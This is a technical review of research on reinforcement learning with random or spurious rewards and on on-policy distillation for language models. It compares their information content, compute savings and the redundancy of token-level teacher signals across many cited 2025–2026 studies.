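Random rewards carry no information about correctness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

This is surprising because random rewards give the student no consistent direction. If the advantage $A$ is independent of the text, the average update is

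$$\mathbb{E}[S \cdot A] = \mathbb{E}[S]\,\mathbb{E}[A] = 0$$

The score function $S$ averages to zero because making some texts more likely must make others less likely. Any consistent gain must come from something this formula leaves out.

One possible explanation is clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability and may favour tokens that are already likely. Another is contamination, where the test problems were in the model's pretraining data. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest correctly for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards gave consistent gains on a new benchmark that could not have been in any model's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) rewarded incorrect answers and found substantial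 gains for Qwen3-8B but not for comparable Llama and OLMo models, which also points to memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards did not help consistently, even for one kind of model, and sometimes did harm.

Contamination cannot explain everything. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems and saved copies of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, from different stages of its training. They proved that a reward decided by coin toss carries zero bits about correctness, since replacing the answer key with any other would leave the training run unchanged. They then measured the average gain from correct and random rewards:

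- **After 34 billion tokens of pretraining:** correct rewards added 0.4 points and random rewards 0.5.
- **After 3,896 billion tokens:** correct rewards added 79.5 points, from a start of 2.5%, and random rewards added 4.3.
- **After 5 billion tokens of mid-training:** random rewards added 26.8 points, from a start of 13.5%.

The last figure depends heavily on four of the eight runs, which reached between 59.0% and 77.5% and produced most of the average gain. Across twelve copies from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to this gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three.

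Mao and colleagues also trained two neighbouring copies on identical attempts with identical random rewards. The earlier copy gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5 when both trained on the earlier copy's attempts. They gained 2.9 and 13.7 when both trained on the later copy's attempts. The training signal was the same, so the difference must come from the copies themselves. Mao and colleagues suggest that the prompt brings out useful behaviour, which some runs happen to reinforce. As evidence, one copy reached 68.5% after training on meaningless questions with an instruction to solve a maths problem, but never exceeded 23% without the instruction.

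These results make it harder to infer from a rise in accuracy how many reward bits produced it, especially for Qwen models on maths. This is less of a problem for Thinking Machines' rank-1 result, because it used a Llama model. Correct rewards still matter, since they added 75 points more than random rewards for the copy of the model from the end of pretraining.

### Low pass rates and distant skills

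Even when a skill takes few bits to learn, a student with a low pass rate needs many attempts to collect them. Suppose a skill needs 208 well-chosen bits, as many as the 13-parameter adapter can store. At a pass rate of 50%, the student could collect them in 208 attempts. At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, each bit takes about 5,500 attempts, so the student would need about 1.1 million attempts unless its pass rate rose along the way.

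The student must also be close to the skill already, and the pass rate doesn't fully measure this. Mao and colleagues found two copies of OLMo-2 that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic problems, so rewards would provide about 0.22 bits per attempt for either copy. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one copy and 55% for the other.

Some tasks also require more information than a tiny adapter can store. Ten thousand unrelated ten-digit phone numbers contain about 332,000 bits, and learning a general habit would not help a model recall them. Reinforcement learning would be an impractical way to teach them, since a random guess is right once in 10 billion attempts. A list of the numbers would provide all the information directly.

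In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord guesses that the shortage of bits will limit the range of tasks models can do rather than how well they do each one. He cites DeepMind's game-playing agents as an example. Reinforcement learning made them superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. DeepMind's superhuman Go player could not play tic-tac-toe. Next-token prediction, by contrast, gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 abilities that their developers had not expected. Ord expects fewer unexpected abilities as companies rely more on reinforcement learning.

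Recent experiments show more transfer between subjects than we would expect from the game-playing agents. Wang and colleagues' model improved from 48.0% to 55.8% on an easy set of science questions after training on one maths problem, although training on all 1,209 problems lowered its score to 42.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen maths problem improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. Zhu, Alur and Kang tested each of their four specialized students on the other three subjects. In nine of the twelve cases, the accuracy they could guarantee was higher than the untrained model's measured accuracy. The maths student transferred best, with a gain of 25.9 points on general knowledge. The student trained on database queries had a guaranteed accuracy on maths 4 points below the untrained model's measured accuracy.

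All these tests use questions whose answers a program can check, so a student could improve on them by reasoning more carefully or presenting its answers properly. Ord's prediction also covers subjects far from anything the developers trained on, such as fashion advice or the politics of the Ming dynasty, where better reasoning cannot supply facts the model never learned.

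## On-policy distillation: the algorithm and its measured savings

In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores every token the student generates. Researchers have reported that this cuts compute by a factor of 6 to 100, but in a November 2026 comparison, it saved none with most teachers. The results depend heavily on the teacher and on which computation the researchers count.

### One training step

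Thinking Machines built its version on an existing reinforcement learning program. Each step has four stages:

1. The student attempts a batch of problems, by default 64 problems with four attempts at each. The program records the probability the student gave to every token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads each attempt, and the program records the probability the teacher would have given to the same tokens. This takes one forward pass, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel.
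3. The program sets each token's advantage to the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
4. The program updates the student with the same policy-gradient formula that it would use for outcome rewards.

In symbols, with $\pi_T$ for the teacher, the advantage of token $a_t$ after prefix $s_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(a_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t)}$$

Here both models' probabilities are conditional on $s_t$.

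Suppose the problem is 2 + 3 × 4 and the student begins "First add 2", which is the start of a wrong solution.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| "add" | 0.50 | 0.0625 | −3 |
| "2" | 0.45 | 0.90 | +1 |

The update makes "add" much less likely after "First". It also makes "2" more likely after "First add", because "2" is the obvious continuation once "add" is there. GRPO would give all three tokens the same negative advantage. Thinking Machines shows a real case in which a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and didn't account for melting. The largest penalties fell on tokens that began misleading phrases. The wrong final answer got no penalty, since it was predictable from the text before it.

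The average advantage at a given prefix is the negative of the reverse KL, so training brings the student closer to the teacher on text the student writes. Computing the advantages doesn't require a checker or a correct answer.

Unlike an outcome reward, this advantage depends on the student's own parameters, which could in principle bias the update. Zhao (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Adventures*, shows that it does not. The exact gradient at one prefix is

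$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_T(a)} + 1\right)\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(a)\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)\right]$$

The extra 1 comes from the student's changing probability, and it drops out because the score function averages to zero. But when Zhao used a different, less noisy estimate of reverse KL as the advantage, the updates were biased and the run collapsed.

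### Origins and the zero discount

The method dates from June 2023, when two groups published versions of it. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) introduced Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD). In GKD, the student writes a chosen fraction of the training texts and the rest come from a fixed dataset. The student learns to match the teacher's full next-token distribution at every prefix. The experiments covered summarization, translation and arithmetic, with a teacher of 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. Training on the students' own text produced gains 1.7 to 2.1 times as large as those from older distillation methods.

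*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treated distillation as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a token's advantage includes the scores of all the tokens after it. A discount factor controls how much those later scores count. With a discount of 1, the three tokens in "First add 2" get advantages of −2, −2 and +1, so the low score for "add" also lowers the advantage of "First". With a discount of 0, they get 0, −3 and +1, which are their own scores. GKD in effect uses a discount of 0, because it ignores how a change in the student would alter the prefixes the student reaches.

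Gu and colleagues showed that the gradient of reverse KL over whole attempts splits into a single-step part and a long-range part, and a zero discount drops the long-range part. Suppose a student and its teacher both open a problem with algebra half the time and with a list of cases the other half, but the student can match the teacher only at algebra. The long-range part would push the student toward algebra because its later tokens score better there. With a zero discount, neither opening gets a penalty, and the student has to learn to list cases properly.

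Gu and colleagues found that the long-range part, a sum of later scores, favoured short answers, to the point where students wrote nothing. To correct this, they divided each sum by the number of tokens in it. Thinking Machines acknowledges that a positive discount factor is mathematically more correct, but it saw no improvement from using one and chose zero for simplicity.

### How much of the teacher's distribution to use

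Thinking Machines' version uses only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls this the sampled-token variant and distinguishes it from variants that compare the teacher and student over the full vocabulary or over the student's most likely tokens.

In the earlier word problem, the teacher assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to "add", "subtract" and "multiply", while the student assigns them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The table shows how far each update pushes the student's score for each word, in bits.

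| Update | "add" | "subtract" | "multiply" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | +0.3125 | +0.0625 | −0.375 |
| Student writes "add" (a quarter of the time) | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Student writes "subtract" (a quarter) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Student writes "multiply" (half) | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.50 |

As with hard and soft labels, the sampled updates average to the full update and differ from it only by noise. Using the full distribution avoids this noise but takes more memory. For 256 attempts of 4,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, it contains about 154 billion probabilities, which take roughly 300 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Keeping only the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position reduces this by a factor of more than 9,000. This may lose little, because Li and colleagues found that the likely tokens shared by the student and teacher held 97% to 99% of the probability in successful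 runs.

Afsharrad, Abedsoltan and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, trained two versions of a small model to plan a car's path, one using the teacher's full distribution over tokens and the other using only the sampled tokens. The full-distribution student did better on every measure. However, half of its training texts were correct examples from the dataset, while the sampled-token student learned from its own attempts, so the full distribution may not account for the whole difference.

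The sampled-token variant always uses reverse KL, because the student draws the tokens. Forward KL requires the teacher's full distribution, or a token drawn from the teacher at each of the student's prefixes. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task, and that moving toward reverse KL made outputs less varied. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) reports that forward and reverse KL perform roughly the same in practice. Zhao tried three other divergences, and average scores changed by at most half a point, though each result came from a single run.

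Reverse KL works less well when the student rarely writes what the teacher would. If the teacher opens with "Let" half the time and the student does so 1% of the time, "Let" has an advantage of +5.6 bits, but the student samples it in only one attempt in a hundred. For this reason, Thinking Machines generally starts from a student already trained on relevant text, often the output of a stronger model.

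### Savings with a stronger teacher

The result that drew most attention to the method comes from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Yang, Li and colleagues took one 8-billion-parameter model, already trained on text from larger Qwen models, and continued training it in two ways on maths and coding problems.

| Training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 42.8% | – |
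| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 1,800 |

Distillation raised the student's AIME'24 score by 19.4 points, compared with 12.6 for reinforcement learning, and used a tenth of the GPU hours. Yang and colleagues also argue that distillation expanded the range of problems the student could solve. With 64 attempts per problem, distillation raised the share of problems the student solved at least once from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME'24 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME'25, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. Each test has 30 problems, so each increase is one additional problem solved.

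The comparison confounds the density of the signal with the strength of its source. The distilled student learned from a much larger model already trained with reinforcement learning, while the other student had to find better methods on its own. The 1,800 hours do not include the larger model's reinforcement learning.

Thinking Machines set out to replicate this result but made a different comparison, between on-policy distillation and further fine-tuning on a stronger model's text. It first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 examples of the stronger model's reasoning, which brought the model to 60% on AIME'24. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. Thinking Machines did not run the further fine-tuning. It extrapolated from the earlier scores and estimated that fine-tuning would take about 2 million examples in total to reach 70%.

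By that estimate, on-policy distillation used 9 times less compute if the additional examples already existed, and about 30 times less if a teacher had to write them. The researchers calculated both figures using the compute for a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although they had used an 8-billion-parameter one because it worked slightly better. Counting the smaller teacher's compute instead would raise the lower figure from 9 to about 15. All these figures depend on the extrapolated trend, which Thinking Machines itself calls an optimistic estimate of what fine-tuning can do.

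### Distilling a model back into its own base

Thinking Machines also ran a better-controlled test, in which the teacher had no advantage in size or earlier training. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B-Base with a rank-128 adapter on DeepMath, a set of maths problems. They then used the resulting model as the teacher and distilled it into the original base model, again with a rank-128 adapter. Both runs therefore started from the same parameters and aimed at the same level of performance, which the first run had shown an adapter of this size could reach.

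Distillation reached the teacher's AIME'24 score in fewer than 10 gradient steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. By then, the reverse KL had fallen almost to zero. Thinking Machines reports 7 to 10 times fewer steps and an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute.

For both figures to hold, each distillation step must also have used about 5 to 14 times less compute. Thinking Machines gives two reasons but does not say how much each contributed.

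- **Shorter attempts.** An attempt that stops before its final answer earns no reward, so reinforcement learning needs attempts about as long as those in the final test. A teacher can score an unfinished attempt. If reinforcement learning used 8,000 tokens per attempt and distillation used 2,000, each attempt would cost at least four times less. This saving does not depend on the number of scores, since one overall grade for the first 2,000 tokens would allow it too.
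- **Smaller batches.** Thinking Machines attributes the smaller batches to the larger number of bits per episode, which makes each update less noisy. The density of the signal is therefore a direct cause of this saving.

In *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test that shows how much the number of attempts affects the compute savings. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, using eight attempts per problem, until it averaged 33.9% on three sets of competition problems. This took 10.1 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). Distilling this model back into its base took 1.62 exaFLOPs with eight attempts per problem, about 6 times less than GRPO, and 0.2 exaFLOPs with one attempt, about 50 times less.

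The other seven attempts at each problem evidently added almost nothing to distillation. But GRPO cannot learn from one attempt per problem, because the group's average reward would equal that attempt's reward, making every advantage zero.

Schulman and colleagues' bit count had suggested a much larger difference, with the model learning about 1,000 times less information per token from reinforcement learning. If steps were proportional to bits, distillation would have needed less than a tenth of one step to match 70 steps of reinforcement learning. No method could do this, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so training takes several steps even when the signal is perfectly precise. The step count therefore understates how much more the student learned from each example.

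Compute is fairer to compare with a per-token figure because it is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. But the compute saving of 50 to 100 times is still 10 to 20 times smaller than expected from the bit count. Much of the teacher's signal was probably redundant or related to behavior that didn't affect the score.

### Search and transfer

The test leaves out the compute used to find the behaviour that the student copied. Producing the teacher required the 70 steps of reinforcement learning, and running both stages takes 1% to 2% more compute than reinforcement learning alone.

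Thinking Machines explains this by arguing that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute on search. The model tries small variations on its current strategy and occasionally finds a better one by luck, passing through many intermediate strategies that it later abandons. Distillation transfers only the final strategy, so the student can skip this search.

If dense scores alone produced the savings, any strong teacher that scored every token should teach quickly, whereas if transfer matters, the teacher must also have something new that the student can copy. Several 2026 experiments changed the teacher while keeping the scores equally dense.

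Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it with its own earlier version as the teacher. The student lost all the gains from reinforcement learning. Its performance fell by almost exactly as much with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. The student copied its teacher's way of reasoning even when that made it worse. Teachers that had undergone additional reinforcement learning produced much larger gains than teachers from the student's own training pipeline.

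The student does not seem to be copying answers. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a teacher with additional reinforcement learning improved its student even when the teacher could not solve any of the training problems. A teacher trained with the same recipe as the student was ineffective even when it could solve all of them.

Facts are harder to transfer than procedures. In synthetic experiments, *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) taught students either a procedure or a set of facts that only the teacher knew. Students taught the procedure went from almost no correct attempts to more than 95%. On problems that required the facts, no student exceeded about 30%. The remaining disagreement between teacher and student occurred mostly at digits that depended on a missing fact, where the teacher assigned high probability to one digit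 and the student spread its probability over several.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Foresee*, looked for an explanation in the parameters. They found that on-policy distillation settles early on a few directions of change, while reinforcement learning spreads its changes more widely and keeps changing direction. When they enlarged a student's parameter changes from 10% of the way through distillation to their final size, the student recovered about 80% of its final reasoning performance. We would also expect this pattern from transfer, because a fixed teacher gives the student the same target from the first step, whereas a model that is still searching has to change direction whenever it finds a better strategy.

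### Comparisons at equal compute

Reported savings often exclude the computation used to prepare the teacher. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), for example, reports 16.42 GPU hours for training a student, a figure that excludes the teacher's reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues searched for earlier work comparing on-policy distillation with GRPO at equal amounts of computation and found none.

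They counted 10 operations per student parameter for each token under GRPO. Distillation adds 2 per teacher parameter. When the student and teacher have 4 billion parameters each, distillation takes 20% more computation per token than GRPO. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, it takes 4.8 times as much. The difference in running time is usually smaller, because the teacher's pass is easy to run in parallel. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), scoring each attempt with three models instead of one made a step only 20% longer, because generating the student's attempts took most of the time.

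GRPO generally outperformed distillation when the teacher did not come from the student's own training. Liu and colleagues distilled finished Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and GRPO was more accurate than distillation at every level of compute. On coding problems, a 4-billion-parameter student trained with GRPO reached 46.4% after 0.6 exaFLOPs, while the best distilled student peaked at 36.7% after 45.7 exaFLOPs. Using less compute for the teacher pass would not have changed this result, because the distilled student never reached GRPO's score.

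Liu and colleagues also selected problems on which dense scores should help most, those that the student had failed in all 32 attempts and the teacher had solved more than 60% of the time. GRPO still reached higher accuracy on new problems of this kind. Rewards may have been less scarce than the selection implies, because a student with a 9% pass rate would fail all 32 attempts on about one problem in 20. The result still undermines the idea that a strong teacher's scores are always the better signal when successes are rare.

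Changing the learning rate, batch size, KL estimator and several other settings did not reverse the ranking. Only training on a single attempt per problem let distillation overtake GRPO, and it did so on maths but not on code. The attempts written by students of unrelated teachers also grew until they reached the maximum length, so every step took more compute.

Using larger models from the same family as teachers gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues trained base models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters with GRPO and used each to teach the 4-billion base model. All three students improved quickly, to 35.8%, 34.5% and 33.0%, but only the student of the 4-billion teacher matched its teacher. In another model family, a student taught by its own trained version reached 51%, although that teacher scored only 40%. Liu and colleagues have no explanation for this.

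These findings are hard to reconcile with the Qwen3 report, where using larger teachers cut GPU hours by 90%. The student in that report had already trained on text from larger models and scored 55%, and improving on that score with reinforcement learning may take a lot of compute. But Liu and colleagues also tested students that had first trained on a reasoning model's text, and GRPO still did better. The scale of that earlier training and the quality of the reinforcement learning baseline could both explain the difference.

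Modified versions of the algorithm may also outperform GRPO. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that one such version, using an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained with GRPO, raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 10% to more than 41% on AIME'24 in 150 updates. GRPO reached 35% in 240 updates. The comparison counts updates rather than compute and omits the teacher's training.

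Distillation can save compute when a developer wants to combine several skills, even counting the reinforcement learning used to train the teachers. Liu and colleagues trained separate copies of one base model on maths and on code with GRPO, which used 10.7 exaFLOPs in total. Distilling both specialists into a single student used another 0.55 exaFLOPs. The full procedure matched the best result from GRPO training on both subjects at once, with 42% less compute. With four subjects, it used 31.6% less.

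## How much of the token-level signal is new

A student model learns less than seven times as much from a 7,000-token attempt as from a 1,000-token one, even though it receives seven times as many teacher scores. Scores at different positions push the student's parameters in similar directions, so later scores partly repeat earlier ones. How soon this happens depends on the student and the training problems.

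### Cutting the same attempts at different lengths

In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the student, on one competition problem. It asks for the sum of 1/(2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ) over all non-negative whole numbers a, b and c with a + b + c even. They sampled 64 attempts from the student before training and reused them throughout. In separate runs, the student received scores for only the first 128, 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 7,168 tokens of each attempt.

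The attempts never changed, so a longer cutoff only added scores at later positions. Extending the cutoff beyond 1,024 tokens improved accuracy little on two sets of competition problems, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025. The training loss fell quickly in every run, so the runs with short cutoffs had not failed to learn.

Later tokens might add little because their scores are weak, or because the student has already learned the same things from earlier tokens. To find out which, Yao and colleagues kept the attempts that were at least 4,096 tokens long and divided the first 4,096 tokens of each into four blocks. They trained four copies of the student, each for 250 updates on the scores from one block. Each copy still received the text before its block as context.

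They measured the gap between student and teacher by averaging the advantages of the tokens in the attempts, ignoring their signs.

| Block with scores | Gap closed in block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 63.9% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 56.5% |
| 2 | 66.8% | 92.2% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| 3 | 60.5% | 70.4% | 92.0% | 65.8% | 55.4% |
| 4 | 54.2% | 66.1% | 67.2% | 91.7% | 52.6% |

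The student learned the last block as thoroughly as the first, so the late scores are not a weaker signal. But training on any one block also closed 46% to 70% of the gap in the blocks without scores. On average, training on a quarter of the tokens closed 69% of the gap across all four blocks. It would have closed only 23% if training on one block had not helped with the others.

All four blocks come from attempts at the same problem, so part of this transfer may be knowledge specific to that problem, such as which combinations of odd and even numbers are possible. The measure also ignores tokens the student could have written but didn't. A smaller gap does not guarantee better performance at maths. Training on block 1 closed the least of the total gap but gave the highest accuracy, although the test has only 70 problems, so chance could explain differences of a few points.

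### Comparing the updates

Yao and colleagues also compared the gradients at different token positions. They took one attempt at each of many problems, divided the first 4,096 tokens into 32 blocks of 128, and calculated the update from each block alone. The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The average similarity between blocks was 0.53 for maths and 0.68 for code, and every pair was above 0.17. Two unrelated directions in a model with more than a billion parameters would have a similarity very close to 0. The attempts answered different problems, so the details of a single problem cannot explain this overlap.

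These averages limit how many distinct directions the 32 updates can contain. One way to count directions is the participation ratio, which divides $K^2$ by the sum of the squared similarities over all ordered pairs of the $K$ updates, including each update with itself. The ratio is $K$ if the updates are all at right angles and 1 if they all point the same way. If the average similarity between different blocks is $c$, then

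$$K_{\text{eff}} \le \frac{K}{1+(K-1)c^2}$$

By this count, the 32 blocks supply at most 3.3 directions for maths and 2.1 for code. The count gives little weight to small differences between updates, though some of those differences may be useful.

Subtracting the average update from a block's update leaves a residual, the part specific to that position. To see whether residuals recur, the researchers split attempts at the same maths problem into two halves and compared the residuals at matching positions. The similarity was 0.79 for the first 128 tokens but averaged 0.07 beyond token 1,024, where the complete updates still had a similarity of 0.56. For code, where the two halves contained different problems, the averages were 0.08 for residuals and 0.59 for complete updates.

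A residual that does not recur may still be useful. Around token 1,800, the model was reorganizing its argument in one attempt at the maths problem and checking its final answer in another. The right corrections for the two attempts have little in common, so averaging by position hides them.

All these gradients come from the student before distillation. The shared direction may matter less once the student has followed it for a few hundred updates, and the residuals would then account for more of the remaining learning.

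### Stochastic horizons

If late scores are mostly repetition but not entirely, a developer can save compute by collecting them less often. Yao and colleagues propose stochastic horizons, in which the program draws a random length limit before each update and stops every attempt in the batch there. The limits are multiples of 1,024 tokens up to 7,168, and the probability of a limit of at least $k$ blocks is $k^{-\alpha}$. A higher $\alpha$ therefore means shorter attempts. They trained on about 17,000 maths problems with several values of $\alpha$:

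| α | Updates that stop at 1,024 tokens | Average limit | Final maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary distillation) | 0% | 7,168 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 2,655 | 63.2% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 1,928 | 58.9% |
| 5 | 97% | 1,062 | 58.2% |

With $\alpha = 1$, each update took about 45% of the time and tokens of ordinary distillation. The number of updates was the same, so the whole run used less than half the compute and reached similar accuracy. Longer attempts worked better for code, where $\alpha = 0.5$ gave the best trade-off and used about 60% of the usual compute.

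Accuracy fell by about 4 points when nearly every update stopped at 1,024 tokens, so later tokens seem to matter more over a full training set than in the experiment with 64 fixed attempts. The savings were also less clear when one student learned maths, code and instruction following from three teachers. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ left the code score unchanged but lowered the two maths scores by 2.8 and 4.5 points.

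### One problem and thousands of attempts

The teacher's signal also overlaps between problems. Thinking Machines repeated its test of distilling a model back into its own base, using only one prompt, which asks for the limit of √x(∛(x+1) − ∛(x−1)) as x goes to infinity. After 20 steps of 256 attempts each (5,120 in total), the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME'24. Knowing that the limit is 0 doesn't help on AIME, so the student must have learned more general habits from the teacher's scores on its attempts.

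*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) compares training on one problem with training on a full set of 17,000, using the same student and maths teacher that Yao and colleagues later used. Before training, the student averaged about 59% on three maths benchmarks. After 300 steps, it reached 68.5% with one problem and 69.8% with the full set. By step 1,000 the gap had widened, with 68.4% for one problem and 72.1% for the full set. A problem that the student never solved worked about as well as one it nearly always solved, although outcome rewards would have taught it almost nothing in either case.

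To explain this, Fu and colleagues measured how varied the student's prefixes were. They represented each prefix by the teacher's internal activity after processing it, and sorted the prefixes from a full training run into 200 clusters. Attempts at one problem reached 71.5% of the clusters, and attempts at 16 dissimilar problems reached 98.9%. Training on those 16 problems also matched the accuracy of training on the full set. The percentages depend on the number of clusters. With 500 clusters, attempts at the single problem reached only 56%.

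The student came within about a point of ordinary training even when the prompt contained no problem, only an empty request that opened its reasoning section. Everyday chat requests, of which only 0.17% appeared to involve maths, worked about as well.

More problems did not make the student learn faster either. By step 300, it had closed 78% to 84% of the gap that remained at step 30, whether it trained on 1, 4, 16 or 17,000 problems. Each update closed a smaller share of the remaining gap than the one before. Even with 64 fixed attempts, accuracy kept rising for about 200 steps. Fu and colleagues conclude that the student has more guidance than the algorithm can use. The number of steps also depends on the learning rate, so their hundreds of steps can't be compared directly with Thinking Machines' 20.

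### Where length and position still matter

In *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same student and maths teacher, and trained on one hard problem with attempts limited to 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 7,168 tokens. Accuracy rose with each increase in the limit. The student trained with the 4,096-token limit agreed with the teacher as closely as the 7,168-token student did up to about token 4,000, and less closely after that.

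Length also explained why hard problems made better training material. Training on one hard problem beat training on an easy one by 3.9 points under the usual length limit, but by only 0.5 points when both were limited to 1,024 tokens. Training on eight hard problems that the student had never solved in 16 attempts gave an average score of 53.6%, compared with 53.7% for the full set.

Hou and colleagues sampled new attempts throughout training, while Yao and colleagues trained their student repeatedly on the same attempts, collected before training began. As that student changed, the later parts of those attempts may have become less like what it would write. This could explain why the fixed attempts stopped helping so early.

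The student's earlier training seems to matter too. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not yet learned to write long solutions. They applied the scores from different parts of its attempts and measured AIME'24 accuracy after 30 steps:

| Tokens with scores | AIME'24 accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 40.0% |
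| First 1,024 | 34.8% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 16.0% |
| 2,049–3,072 | 15.8% |
| 3,073–4,096 | 22.5% |
| Last 1,024 | 23.8% |

The opening helped far more than any other part, but in Yao and colleagues' test the four blocks differed by less than 4 points. A base model may first need to learn how to start a solution, which Yao and colleagues' student already knew how to do.

Zhang and colleagues report that stopping attempts early reduced compute by a factor of 2 to 47. The 47-fold saving is for reaching about 23% on AIME'24, near the start of training. To get the best final accuracy, they raised the limit on attempt length by 256 tokens at each step, which reached 44.0% with about 42% of the compute that ordinary distillation used to reach 44.2%. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) proposes a similar schedule, partly because the teacher's feedback early in training becomes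 less reliable later in an attempt.

Training on openings can also change what a student does much later. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), 40 steps on attempts of about 2,000 tokens moved the student in the intended direction across much longer texts. But when Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model on only the first 1,024 tokens, its disagreement with the teacher grew near the end of its attempts. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, fell from 9.1% to 1.9%, while training on full attempts raised it to 41.3%.

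### Selecting tokens by disagreement

Tokens also differ in how much a model can learn from them. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the 1% of tokens with the most negative advantages contributed nearly half of the total gradient. A small student's maths score rose from a baseline of 6.9% to 7.2% when it trained on only the 60% of positions where the models agreed most, and to 14.6% when it trained on the 20% where they disagreed most.

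Token-level supervision adds very little when the student's text is repetitive. One student repeated the same short sentence until the median KL divergence between student and teacher was 0.0004 nats, or about 0.0006 bits, per token. At that rate, 1,000 more tokens would contain about 0.6 bits of disagreement, less than the 1-bit maximum for one pass-or-fail reward.

### What O(N) means with overlap

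O(N) is still correct as an upper limit. If $F_t$ is again the feedback on token $t$ of an attempt $\tau$, and $Z$ is what the student is trying to learn, the information in $N$ scores is the sum of what each score adds to the ones before it:

$$I(F_{1:N};Z\mid\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} I(F_t;Z\mid F_{1:t-1},\tau)$$

The total information from $N$ scores grows in proportion to $N$ only if later scores add as much as earlier ones. Suppose the teacher differs from the student in one general habit, and every score is a noisy measurement of how strong that habit should be. If the uncertainty about that strength and the noise are both normally distributed, and the uncertainty has a tenth of the noise's variance, $N$ scores provide $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+0.1N)$ bits. The first 1,000 scores give 3.3 bits and the next 9,000 add only 1.7. If each score instead measured a separate habit, with the same uncertainty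 and noise, 10,000 scores would give about 690 bits.

Real attempts fall between these extremes. The shared direction resembles the single habit, and the residuals resemble the separate ones. For 1.5-billion-parameter students that already reason similarly to their teacher, the shared direction seems to account for most of the early gains. Nobody has yet measured how the balance changes with much larger models or longer attempts.

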